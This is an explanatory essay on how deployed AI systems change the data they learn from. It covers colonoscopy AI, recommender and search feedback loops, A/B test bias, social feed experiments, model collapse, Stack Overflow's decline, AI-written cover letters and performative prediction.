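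A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), draws a more worrying conclusion from the same data, suggesting that the AI distracts doctors with tiny growths that hardly matter. Endoscopists found larger adenomas more often without AI, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. But Okumura and colleagues matched similar patients instead of assigning them at random, so the group without AI may have had more cancers to find.

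The letter also raises a problem with using the detection rate as a measure. The rate predicts later cancers, probably because it reflects how thoroughly a doctor inspects the bowel. If AI raises the rate by pointing out tiny adenomas, the rate may no longer reflect that thoroughness, which would be an example of Goodhart's law. A clinic could then report a higher detection rate without preventing any more cancers.

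None of these studies shows the whole loop that Trivedi and colleagues describe, in which doctors catch fewer of the AI's errors and the AI then learns from their mistakes. To show it, researchers would have to track how well doctors and AI perform together, especially on cases the AI gets wrong. Van de Sande and colleagues propose that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular periods with the AI off. Budzyń and colleagues want randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works both with and without AI. To measure the effect of first exposure, such a trial would need doctors who have never used the system, and they will be harder to find as more hospitals adopt it.

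## Recommendation and search systems, their users and their suppliers

A music-streaming service usually has no equivalent of a hospital's records from before it used AI, because most of its data about listeners comes from their reactions to its own earlier recommendations. The service chooses which songs to show, records which ones people play, skip or like, and trains the next version of its recommender on those records. The new version then chooses the songs that appear in the next set of records.

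Suppose a listener enjoys rock and jazz equally and plays half of the songs a music service shows her in each genre. If the service shows her 80 rock songs and 20 jazz songs in a month, it records 40 rock plays and 10 jazz plays. A new version that recommends genres in proportion to past plays will again show her 80 rock songs and 20 jazz songs. Retraining would preserve any other starting split in the same way.

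The listener herself hasn't changed in this example. She could only play the songs she saw, and the service can correct for this by dividing her plays of each genre by the number of times it showed her that genre's songs, which gives 50 per cent for both. Her taste may also change. If she plays 70 per cent of the rock songs she is shown after a year of hearing mostly rock, the corrected figure is accurate, but it describes a preference that the service helped to create. She may also skip a rock song she likes because she doesn't want the service to send her even more rock. The figure then understates how much she enjoys rock, and the service can't tell from its records whether she skipped the song for this reason or out of boredom.

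### Listeners who think about the next recommendation

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people deliberately act to influence their future recommendations. In their model, a naive user reacts to each item for immediate enjoyment, while a strategic user also considers what the system will show next. Suppose a strategic viewer would get 1 unit of enjoyment from a cat video, but expects that clicking on it will bring ten more cat videos worth 0.2 each, while ignoring it will bring ten varied videos worth 0.5 each. Clicking gives her 3 units in total and ignoring gives her 5, so she ignores a video she would have liked. Her behaviour depends on what she believes about the system, even if she is wrong. If she thinks the app tracks only likes, for example, she can watch the video without liking it.

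The researchers recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. Participants used a custom music player for two five-minute sessions. The researchers told half of them that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about what people in general like. Before the second session, they told some participants that the system would now rely more on likes and dislikes, told others that it would rely more on listening time, and told the rest neither. In fact, the player chose every song in both sessions at random, so different recommendations can't explain any differences in behaviour.

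Participants told that likes and dislikes mattered rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those told that listening time mattered. Those told neither were roughly in the middle. Promising people personal recommendations also led them to rate 3.6 more songs, skip three more within the first five seconds, and spend less time on each song.

Participants may have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that the promise of recommendations also increased the use of controls such as pause and rewind, which the instructions never mentioned. This reply works well for the promise but less well for the message about likes, which participants could easily read as an invitation to press the button. If people were trying to improve their recommendations, the message should also have had more effect on those who expected recommendations, but the researchers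 found no clear sign of this. They suggest that participants already believed, from services such as Spotify, that likes count most.

In a survey afterwards, about 47 per cent of participants described adapting their behaviour to influence real platforms. The figure is rough because the researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten sessions, and its counts varied widely. One person gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated because they wanted to hear similar bands. Another played music they disliked in an empty room to stay unpredictable. The first person's rating misrepresented their opinion of the song but probably helped the service find music they would enjoy, while the second person was trying to confuse the service.

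The experiment didn't measure whether recommendations became better or worse, so it is evidence of endogenous non-stationarity but not of a train-test-deploy gap. It also shows why developers should be careful with engagement figures. If a new recommender gets more likes, listeners may be enjoying it more, or they may be using likes to steer it away from poor suggestions.

### Producers and what they learn to make

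Producers have more at stake, because the ranking affects how many people see their work. The operators of a cookery site might find that viewers are happiest with videos longer than ten minutes, because so far only cooks with a lot to demonstrate have made them. If the site then ranks long videos higher, cooks with four minutes of material will stretch it to eleven, and length will stop being a sign of a good video. Operators who measure success by minutes watched may not notice the change for some time.

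Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking social media posts by engagement gradually changes what is available to read, because people who post learn what spreads. An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand users barely changes the supply of posts, so it might show no effect on those users even if ranking had changed the supply a great deal.

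Stalinski's field experiment in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* comes closer to measuring the link between feeds and supply. A browser extension hid toxic content on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from randomly chosen users for six weeks, and those users then wrote less toxic posts themselves. So what people post depends partly on what a platform shows them. But the extension changed only what these users saw, not how widely the platforms spread their posts. They may have written fewer insults because they had fewer to answer, so the experiment doesn't show that people study a ranking rule and adapt to it, as the cooks do.

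Hiding toxic content also reduced the time users spent on the platforms and the number of advertisements they saw, and some of their activity moved to platforms where the extension did nothing. A platform that ranks by engagement therefore has a reason to keep showing toxic posts, and its users will then probably write more of them. This feedback may be bad for users, but it increases engagement.

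### Why a live test can give the wrong answer

Companies usually compare recommenders with an A/B test, which gives a new version to randomly chosen users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. The test measures how real users behave now instead of relying on old records, but the two versions often train on the same pool of data while it runs, so each learns from behaviour that the other produced. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error symbiosis bias.

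Suppose a music service's current recommender suggests only songs with a good record, while a new one also suggests unfamiliar songs. Without any recent data, the current version gets 20 plays per 100 recommendations and the new one gets 18, because some of the unfamiliar songs are bad. But suggesting them reveals which are good. Training either version on recent user data adds 6 plays per 100 recommendations if the data come from users who all have the new version, 2 if they all have the current version, and 4 if half have each.

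| How the service compares them | Current version | New version | Apparent benefit of the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each used by everyone in turn | 22 | 24 | +2 |
| Half the users each, shared data | 24 | 22 | −2 |
| Half the users each, separate data | 21 | 21 | 0 |

The new version is better, but the ordinary test in the second row favours the current one. The current version benefits from what the new version discovers, while the new version's failures count only against its own results. Keeping the data separate removes only half of the error, because each version then trains on half as much data, which hurts the new version more.

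Another option is to assign whole groups of similar users to one version, for example by country. This would give the right answer of +2 if listeners in different countries had no music in common, but real groups overlap. In simulations with 100 users and 1,000 items, Brennan and colleagues found that grouping reduced the bias less than separating the data did and made the estimates less precise, but it didn't add a new bias from having less data. In the worst cases, the ordinary design overstated how often people would take up a recommender's suggestions by a factor of nearly ten.

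The researchers also looked for the bias in a large commercial recommender, using a test that promoted recently published content in some countries. In countries without the promotion, people also engaged more with recent content if their interests overlapped strongly with those of people in countries with it. This would be expected if data from one group had influenced recommendations to the other. However, the evidence is a correlation between countries, which Brennan and colleagues acknowledge is not rigorous proof.

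A small test can also underrate a new recommender. If only 1 per cent of listeners get it and the data are shared, it scores about 20 instead of the 24 it would reach if everyone used it, because so few people are trying unfamiliar songs. A small test also doesn't change what producers make, since a cook has no reason to pad her videos for a rule that affects one viewer in a hundred. She does have a reason when the site applies the rule to everyone. An A/B test can therefore correctly measure the immediate response but miss the later one, as with the poker tests that allowed opponents only one step of learning.

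### The power to steer

A large platform can also benefit from people's responses if it has enough performative power, the largest average change it could cause in their data. Hardt and colleagues write this as

P = maximum over f of the average over u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here u is a participant, either a viewer or someone who makes videos, z(u) is that person's current data, and z_f(u) is what the data would be if the firm took action f. E is the expected value, and "dist" is a measure of difference chosen to suit the question, such as minutes of viewing. The measured effect of any single action gives a lower bound on P, so an outsider can find one without knowing the firm's aims or defining its market.

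Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured such a lower bound for web search. Their question came from a European competition case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping comparison service in search results. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024. To find out how much the arrangement of results affects traffic, the researchers built a browser extension that randomly rearranged the page each time someone searched, in about 40 milliseconds, too fast for users to notice. Over five months, 85 people made 56,971 clicks, of which the researchers analysed 45,625, almost all on Google.

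In Google's normal order, the top result got 43 per cent of clicks. When the extension swapped it with the second result, it got 24 per cent. Swapping it with the third cost it 27 percentage points. Advertisements and shopping boxes add to the effect. On searches where a shopping box normally appears, the researchers compared pages with and without these elements:

| Change to the page | Share of its clicks the top result loses |
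|---|---|
| Add a shopping box | 23% |
| Add advertisements and a shopping box | 44% |
| Add a shopping box and move the result down one place | 53% |
| Add both and move the result down one place | 66% |

Only 3.2 per cent of the clicks came from such searches, so the figures in the table are less certain than those for reordering alone. The researchers also recruited participants through personal contacts, who may not be typical users. But the Commission had reported a similar loss for a two-place drop in Britain, which suggests that the main result isn't specific to this group.

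In every order the researchers tried, the result in first place got the most clicks on average. A search engine that ranked results only by clicks would therefore tend to confirm whichever order it started with, much as the music service confirms its split between rock and jazz. Clicks still contain information about quality, since Google's usual top result got more clicks in first place than the other results did when the extension moved them there. An engine can measure this difference only by occasionally changing the order.

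The gain from steering is easiest to see in a platform's prediction errors. Suppose a video site predicts whether viewers will finish a series, and measures its loss as the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, counting 1 for finishing and 0 for stopping. In the old records, half of viewers finish. The best prediction is 0.5, with a loss of 0.25. Another model predicts 0.9, and its loss on the same records is 0.41. But the site promotes any series with a high prediction and plays each new episode automatically, and 90 per cent of viewers now finish. The loss in use is 0.09:

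loss in use = loss on old data + change caused by steering = 0.41 − 0.32

A developer who tested both models on the old records would reject the one that turns out to be more accurate. The site has made its viewers' behaviour easier to predict without learning anything new about what they want. Hardt and colleagues warn that a platform could do this by recommending addictive content, so viewers may be worse off even though the train-test-deploy gap is negative.

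### What feed experiments show about polarisation

Trivedi and colleagues write that recommenders designed to maximise engagement "produce polarization as a byproduct of success". Field experiments give this claim mixed support. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. The switch changed what people saw and made them use the platforms less, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes over three months.

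Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suggest that switching an algorithm off may be the wrong way to test its effects. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement and moved some opinions in a conservative direction. For example, the share of users who considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable was 5.5 percentage points higher among those who switched than among those who kept the chronological feed. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no significant effect on these opinions.

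The accounts people follow may explain the difference. X's algorithm promoted conservative posts, and some users began to follow the political activists it showed them. A chronological feed contains posts from the accounts a user follows, so it still reflects what the algorithm promoted earlier, even after the user switches the algorithm off. This complicates the comparison, as it does when doctors are tested without AI after they have become used to it. Alternatively, the 24 per cent of participants who had been using the chronological feed, rather than X's algorithmic default, may have differed from the rest in ways that made them easier to influence.

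Gauthier and colleagues found that switching X's algorithm on or off had no significant effect on affective polarisation, meaning hostility towards the opposing party. The algorithm therefore seems to have changed some political opinions without making people dislike the other side more, at least over seven weeks.

But hostile posts can increase that dislike. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a language model to identify posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility between parties. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, their browser extension moved such posts down in some participants' X feeds and added more of them to others', for a week after a three-day baseline period. Among the 1,256 people who completed the study, those who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees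 warmer towards the opposing party than their control group, on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term trend in the United States. Both confidence intervals come close to zero, so the effects could be much smaller, and the study doesn't show how long they last.

The two X experiments can both be right, because Piccardi and colleagues changed people's exposure to one kind of post, cutting it by 91 per cent in one group, while Gauthier and colleagues compared two complete feeds that differed in many ways. It is less clear whether ranking by engagement favours hostile posts. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than others, but that hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. 24matins' *X pousse les contenus qui provoquent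 la colère* (2026) reports that a later study of 715 American users' feeds found that X's algorithm promotes posts that provoke anger, and that replies in particular make them more visible.

The experiments also differ in how showing less hostility affected engagement. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change, while Stalinski found that people spent less time on the platforms. Stalinski's experiment lasted six weeks instead of one and hid toxic content in general, so the results are not directly comparable. In any case, X's algorithm increased engagement. If it also increases polarisation, that mainly harms society, so it would not show that the system undermines its own objective.

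All of these experiments changed the feeds of relatively few people, so they can't show how producers respond when a platform changes its ranking for everyone. Independent researchers can rarely run such experiments because the platforms control the ranking. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) proposes using open networks such as Bluesky, where outsiders can run their own recommendation systems for real users. A researcher could announce a new ranking rule and record whether people change what they post, provided enough users adopt the feed for producers to benefit from adapting to it.

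## Language models and the writing they learn from

People who make videos may change them to suit a site's ranking, but people who write may stop because a language model can do the job instead. A programmer who gets an answer from a chatbot doesn't need to post the question publicly, so later models can't learn from the replies. The chatbot's text may also end up online, where developers collect it as training data. A polished letter reveals less about its sender when anyone can produce one in seconds.

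### How a rare recipe disappears

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100 recipes, two of which are for goat. The model learns the proportions perfectly, so each recipe it writes has a 2 per cent chance of being for goat. A second developer trains a new model on 100 of these recipes alone, and each later model is trained the same way on the recipes of the one before. The chance that none of the first model's 100 recipes is for goat is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13 per cent. If that happens, no later model will write a goat recipe. If exactly one is for goat, each recipe the second model writes has a 1 per cent chance of being for goat, and the chance that the next 100 include none rises to 37 per cent.

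Nothing in this process favours other meats, and the expected number of goat recipes is always two. But although the number can recover after falling to one, it stays at zero once it gets there. The chance that goat has disappeared is a little over half after five rounds and about 70 per cent after ten. As the chain continues, that chance approaches 98 per cent, and in the other 2 per cent of cases every recipe ends up being for goat.

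Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this process model collapse. The model first loses rare items, and later its output has little variety and barely resembles the original data. The recipe example includes only the error from taking a limited sample. Real models also have errors because they can't represent every pattern and training doesn't find the best possible fit.

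The researchers tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it further on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a new dataset of the same size, trained the next generation on that dataset, and repeated the process. When given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. When each generation was also trained on a random tenth of the original data, performance fell only slightly. The models generated text with a search method that favours likely continuations, which probably made unusual text disappear faster than random sampling would have.

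### Keeping the original data

Old web pages mostly stay online when new ones appear. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) therefore compared two ways of building each new dataset: replacing the old data with the latest model's output, and adding that output to all the earlier data.

If the second recipe developer keeps the original 100 recipes and adds 100 new ones each round, goat can't disappear, and the error in its share stays limited. The new batch is half of the data in the first round, a third in the second and a quarter in the third, so its random error adds only 1/4, then 1/9, then 1/16 as much to the variance (the average squared error) as a full replacement would. These fractions add up to less than 0.65, however many rounds follow. Goat's share would typically end up about 1 percentage point away from the original 2 per cent, so goat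 could become half as common.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove a similar limit for simple linear models. They also trained successive small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on short children's stories. Test error rose when generated stories replaced the earlier data, and stayed level or fell when they were added to it. Dataset size doesn't fully explain the difference, because models trained on an equally large set of only generated stories still got worse, though more slowly. With a model that generates faces, error rose slowly even when the original photographs stayed in the data, but details such as glasses seemed to vanish, so an average score can hide the loss of rare features.

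GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "original" children's stories. The language experiment therefore shows that keeping a fixed reference set helps, even when models wrote it, but it can't show that human writing is irreplaceable.

Researchers have since asked how much original data a developer needs. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a proof that avoiding collapse requires a non-negligible share of real data. But in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' linear models, the error stays bounded when data accumulate, even though the original share shrinks towards zero. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) cites *Model collapse is avoidable even as real data vanishes* (2026), which gives a precise criterion for the simple case of repeatedly estimating a bell curve. The amount needed evidently depends on how each round combines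 old and new data, so there is no single percentage of machine-written text at which models start to collapse.

That percentage is also hard to measure. Freelancer.com, a freelance marketplace with its own AI tool for writing job applications, has good records. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found that applicants used this tool for 14 per cent of applications for coding jobs after ChatGPT's release. The true share of machine-written applications was higher, because the site can't see when someone pastes in text from ChatGPT. Elsewhere, researchers have to infer authorship from the text. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026), for example, looks at vocabulary associated with language models on a network of question sites. But Trivedi and colleagues cite evidence that people's own language is moving towards the models' patterns, so this method may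 mistake human writing for a machine's.

### Fewer questions on Stack Overflow

Programmers ask and answer each other's questions on Stack Overflow, the largest site in that network. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared activity on Stack Overflow with activity on four similar sites before and after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Two of them, the Russian version of Stack Overflow and the Chinese site Segmentfault, serve countries where ChatGPT was officially unavailable. The other two, Mathematics and MathOverflow, cover university and research mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT was then bad at.

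Over the six months after ChatGPT's launch, Stack Overflow had on average 15 per cent fewer posts than expected from trends on the comparison sites. By the end of April 2023 the shortfall was about 25 per cent. The true effect was probably larger, since some people on the comparison sites must have used ChatGPT too. The estimate for questions alone was smaller, at 10 per cent, and less certain. Burtch, Lee and Chen used a different method in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* and, according to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, found a fall of roughly 20 per cent within 15 weeks.

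The comparison sites matter because Stack Overflow was already shrinking, from about 110,000 posts a week in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022, and critics had long complained of hostile moderation. By 2024 the sites were no longer a useful comparison, because people in Russia and China could use other language models and the models had become much better at mathematics. Later figures therefore show the total decline without isolating the part caused by AI. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives the site's own counts: 1,336,266 questions in 2022, 108,981 in 2025, and 12,322 in the first seven months of 2026.

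The questions people still ask are harder. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 54,600 questions about the programming language Python. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total before ChatGPT to 7 per cent three years after its release, while advanced ones rose from 15 to 54 per cent. Han and colleagues conclude that complex knowledge persists, but they measured shares rather than the number of questions. If the same shares applied to the whole site, advanced questions would have fallen from about 16,700 a month in 2022 to 1,800 in December 2025, a drop of almost 90 per cent.

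Some of these losses matter less for training later models. Easy questions fell mostly in subjects that people had already discussed at length, and a model would have learned little from another beginner's question about loops. Questions about new problems held up better at first. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes a study in which questions on existing topics fell by 13.4 per cent after ChatGPT's launch, while those that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9 per cent. By 2026 the site's total was so low that any such increase had probably disappeared.

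It is less clear whether the best contributors left first. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posts by people with more than 100 earlier posts fell by about 15 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for people with 1 to 100. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) reports that a University of Auckland study of 24,304 contributors found that high-reputation users were withdrawing at an accelerating rate. The studies may be compatible, because experts mostly cut back on answering, and other people have less reason to ask when experts answer less.

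Stack Overflow denies that its knowledge is disappearing. In a reply quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company says that developers still come to check AI-generated answers and that AI companies train models on its content. It also cites its latest survey, in which 64 per cent of respondents said they visit less often for simple questions. More than 30,000 people took part, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). However, people who have stopped using the site are less likely to answer its surveys, so the true share may be higher.

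### Publishers, licences and private conversations

Wikipedia's human traffic fell 8 per cent in a year, PPC Land reports, while total visits rose because automated crawlers more than made up the difference. Han and colleagues cite research showing that participation, which doesn't necessarily fall with readership, has declined on both Wikipedia and Stack Overflow. The research found no comparable decline on Reddit, where more people come to talk to each other.

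The more immediate problem for sites that depend on advertising is losing visitors. PPC Land describes an experiment with 1,065 Chrome users in which Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, cut clicks to other websites by 39.8 per cent when they appeared. A publisher then earns less from the pages that the summaries draw on, and has less reason to write new ones or let Google collect them.

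Some publishers have threatened to cut off Google's access to their content, and Reddit's executives have discussed whether supplying Google is still worthwhile. In June 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic for allegedly training on its content without permission. Reddit also sells licences to its content, which brought in $36 million in one quarter, compared with $549 million from advertising. Stack Overflow has a weaker bargaining position because its users' posts carry Creative Commons licences that allow reuse, although OpenAI agreed a partnership with it in 2024.

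These responses make training data scarcer or more expensive, but not equally for every AI developer. A programmer who tells a chatbot that its fix failed, and pastes in the error message, gives the chatbot's owner information that might once have appeared on a public site. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that this gives the leading companies an advantage over new competitors. *Coding Alone?* finds a related change on GitHub, where programmers share code. The link between how much people produce there and how much they take part in public discussion has weakened.

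del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also argue that language models may limit their own future training data. The argument is convincing for public data. But OpenAI, whose product started the decline, may have gained more from private conversations than it lost in public ones, in which case the cost falls on its rivals and on people who used to read the answers for free. As with pricing software, a change that harms others need not undermine the system that caused it.

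### Letters that no longer identify good workers

Before language models, a cover letter tailored to a particular job took time to write. If able workers find that effort easier or more worthwhile, a tailored letter is evidence of ability even if the employer doesn't care about the letter itself. Economists call this a signal.

Galdin and Silbert studied this signal in about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications on Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024. They had a language model, Llama 4 Maverick, score letters from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely they engaged with the job description. The site's click records showed how long applicants spent on each letter.

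| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Average score with the site's AI tool | – | 11.9 |
| Price cut that helps an applicant as much as a typical rise in score | $26 | $15 |
| Extra chance of a five-star result for each point of score | 1.7 percentage points | None |

A "typical rise" is one standard deviation. Applicants in the study asked for between $30 and $250. The last row covers only people who got the job. It includes fewer jobs from the later period, but its margin of error is about half a percentage point, so chance can't explain the change.

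The time applicants spent still predicted good work almost as well as before, but employers can't see it. Previously they could infer it from the letter, because people who spent longer wrote more tailored letters. Among letters written with the site's AI tool, those that took longer had lower scores. Scores varied more than before, so the letters hadn't all become alike, but employers could no longer use the differences to tell who would do the job well.

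This is a clear example of the train-test-deploy gap. Before ChatGPT, applicants with the highest scores were nearly four times as likely as average to get the job. A developer who tested a letter-writing tool on those records would have expected it to help its users greatly, since about half of its letters scored above 12. But once many people used such tools and employers had adjusted, the hiring rate was roughly the same at every score. The first few users may have gained a lot. Later users may still need the tool to keep up with other applicants, so the result doesn't show that they would do better without it.

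### Results from the model of the job market

Galdin and Silbert got their best-known figures from a simulation. They estimated a model of the market from data from before ChatGPT, then calculated what would happen if letters carried no information. In that scenario, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Wages fall by 5 per cent, partly because able workers tend to have higher costs and are hired less often when applicants compete mainly on price. Employers end up less than 1 per cent better off, because lower wages more than make up for weaker hires.

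These changes in who gets hired come from a simulation, not from observed hiring. The researchers infer ability from applicants' effort and prices, and the simulation removes the signal completely, although employers in 2024 still gave it some weight. The simulation also leaves out other effects of language models, such as changes in how well workers do the job once hired.

Observed outcomes changed less. The average winning price fell from $113 to $108, close to the simulated 5 per cent drop, but the number of applicants per job also doubled, which could have lowered prices by itself. The shares of jobs filled and completed barely changed. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), which also uses data from Freelancer.com, likewise finds that AI made cover letters less informative, but finds no evidence that it affected overall matching rates or wages. It suggests that the damage could be greater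 in markets where employers have less information about applicants from other sources, such as reviews of past work.

An employer who uses software for the first selection may not adjust as these employers did. Llama scored letters from the AI tool more than twice as high, on average, as letters from before ChatGPT. An employer who shortlisted applicants by these scores would favour machine-written applications, even though a high score no longer predicted good work. This would happen even if the model had no bias towards machine-written prose, because the letters were more closely tailored to the job descriptions. Freelancer.com's own ranking avoids the problem because it uses workers' reputation and past performance, not their letters.

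Galdin and Silbert decided against training a scoring model on past successful applications, because what made a letter succeed depended on conditions at the time. A company that trained its screening software on its 2021 hiring decisions has the same problem. Other companies' writing tools changed the data, so the shift is exogenous to the screener and could have happened even if the company had never used the screener.

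### Why the models have kept improving

Language models have improved enormously while people have largely stopped posting on Stack Overflow. Machine-written text online has therefore not made each new generation worse overall so far, though models might have improved even more with the posts that people would otherwise have written. The collapse experiments used small models and trained them on unselected output from the previous version while discarding everything else, which a real developer would have no reason to do. Leading developers no longer disclose their training data, so outsiders can't measure how much of it was written by models.

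Developers can keep archives from before 2022, pay for newer human writing and try to filter out generated text. Filtering is easier when websites help keep such text out. Within a week of ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow banned posts written by it, although moderators can't catch every one. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that AI companies share information about where text came from, because it is unclear how anyone could otherwise track generated text across the whole web.

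Developers also generate training data on purpose, which can work if something other than the model decides which examples to keep. Suppose a model solves a programming problem correctly in one attempt out of ten. If it tries 50 times, it will produce at least one correct solution 99.5 per cent of the time. The developer runs the programs and keeps only those that pass a reliable test. The next model then trains only on correct solutions, although nine tenths of the first model's attempts were wrong. The test adds information between rounds, whereas the goat recipes disappeared because nobody added any.

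Such tests protect correctness but not variety. If nearly all the successful programs use the same method, a rare alternative can still disappear, as goat did, unless the developer deliberately keeps it. Many kinds of writing, such as letters of condolence, also have no reliable automatic test of quality.

Generated data also can't supply facts that nobody has recorded, such as an undocumented fault in software released last month. An AI agent might find the fault by running the software, and Stack Overflow has launched a trial site where agents can share and verify solutions. People used to do this work in public, and the archive they left increasingly describes older tools. A developer could measure the loss by training two models that differ only in whether their data includes public questions posted since 2022, then comparing them on software released since then. If the model trained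 with those questions did much better, the disappearance of such questions would be holding back later models, even if their scores on older tasks kept rising.

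## Whether a more capable system could foresee the response

The bookseller that forecast a profit of 50 and earned nothing had treated sellers' prices as fixed. A more capable system might avoid this mistake by modelling how sellers would react and choosing the policy that would earn the most after they did. Trivedi and colleagues accept that this is a natural objection to their argument. On this view, a world that adapts is only harder to predict, and larger models with more data will learn to predict it, as AI learned to predict how proteins fold.

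*Performative Prediction* makes the objection precise by comparing the performatively optimal model to the choice of a Stackelberg leader. In a Stackelberg game, the leader acts first, anticipating how the followers will respond once they see its action. A leader that knows those responses can't do worse than one that ignores them, because it could make the same choice. When each thousand books cuts its margin by 0.5, the bookseller earns 25 by anticipating the response, compared with 22.2 from repeated retraining.

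The foresight need not be perfect. A company that underestimated the sellers' response by half would buy about 6,700 books a month and still earn 22.2. This weakens Trivedi and colleagues' reply that people, institutions and algorithms are too numerous and varied for a system to model them all. The bookseller needs only one number for the sellers' combined response, though Lucas's argument implies that it may change when their expectations do.

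Trivedi and colleagues give three other reasons for doubt. No data exist on a world that already contains the new system. People act on predictions, which can make the predictions wrong. And counterparties may be modelling the system while it models them, so it has to predict what they predict it will do, and so on without end.

### Forecasts that come true after people react

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because people would act on any forecast with enough authority and so change what it described. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, showed that such reactions don't by themselves make accurate forecasting impossible.

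Suppose a hospital publishes a forecast of the waiting time in its emergency department, and people with minor complaints stay away when the forecast is long. If the forecast is f minutes, the actual wait is 90 − f/2. A forecast of 30 minutes leads to a wait of 75, and a forecast of 90 leads to a wait of 45. But a forecast of 60 minutes leads to a wait of 60, so it is correct even though people react to it.

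A square graph shows why such a forecast exists. The forecast runs along the bottom and the actual wait up the side, both from 0 to 120 minutes, so correct forecasts lie on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The line of actual waits starts above the diagonal, at 90, and ends below it, at 30, so it must cross the diagonal somewhere. Any unbroken curve that runs from the left side of the square to the right without leaving it must also meet the diagonal. The argument therefore requires only that the outcome stay within fixed limits and change continuously with the forecast.

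Finding the correct forecast is harder than proving it exists. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster must know the whole response, including how much people believe the forecast. If only half as many patients paid attention, the wait would be 90 − f/4. The correct forecast would then be 72 minutes, and a forecast of 60 would produce a wait of 75. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of an economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

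If the response also jumps, there may be no single correct forecast. Suppose the wait is 100 minutes whenever the hospital forecasts 60 or less, and 20 minutes whenever it forecasts more. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, addresses this problem by letting the forecaster randomise. If the hospital publishes 60 on half of the days and 61 on the others, its average forecast is 60.5 and the average wait is 60, although every patient waits either 20 or 100 minutes. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can learn such forecasts efficiently by publishing them and observing what happens, without knowing the response in advance, as long as the forecasts affect only the outcomes and not the features.

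People's reactions don't rule out accurate prediction, but an accurate prediction isn't necessarily useful. Suppose a ferry service will run only if enough businesses sign up, and the businesses decide by looking at a published forecast. If the forecast is a 50 per cent chance that the service will run, enough of them sign up half the time. If it is 100 per cent, they all sign up and the ferry runs. Both forecasts are correct, but the first is no more informative than a coin toss. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can pass every test of this kind of accuracy and still have a loss as high as the worst alternative model would have had. Methods that aim for accuracy lead to stable models, but to find the best result, a system still has to learn what would follow from forecasts it hasn't made.

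### When both sides are predicting

When counterparties study a system as closely as it studies them, each side tries to predict the other's predictions, in a chain with no natural end. This doesn't happen with a hospital's patients, who don't try to work out how it makes its forecasts. Trivedi and colleagues, citing Nachbar's *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1997), argue that any real system has to cut the chain off somewhere, and that doing so brings back the assumption that others stay fixed.

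Nachbar's 1996 working paper uses the game of matching pennies, in which Ann and Bob each show heads or tails. Ann wins if the coins match, and Bob wins if they differ. Suppose each believes the other will always show heads, always show tails, or toss the coin every round, and gives each possibility some probability. A sensible plan is to watch the first round and then play the best reply to whatever the other player showed.

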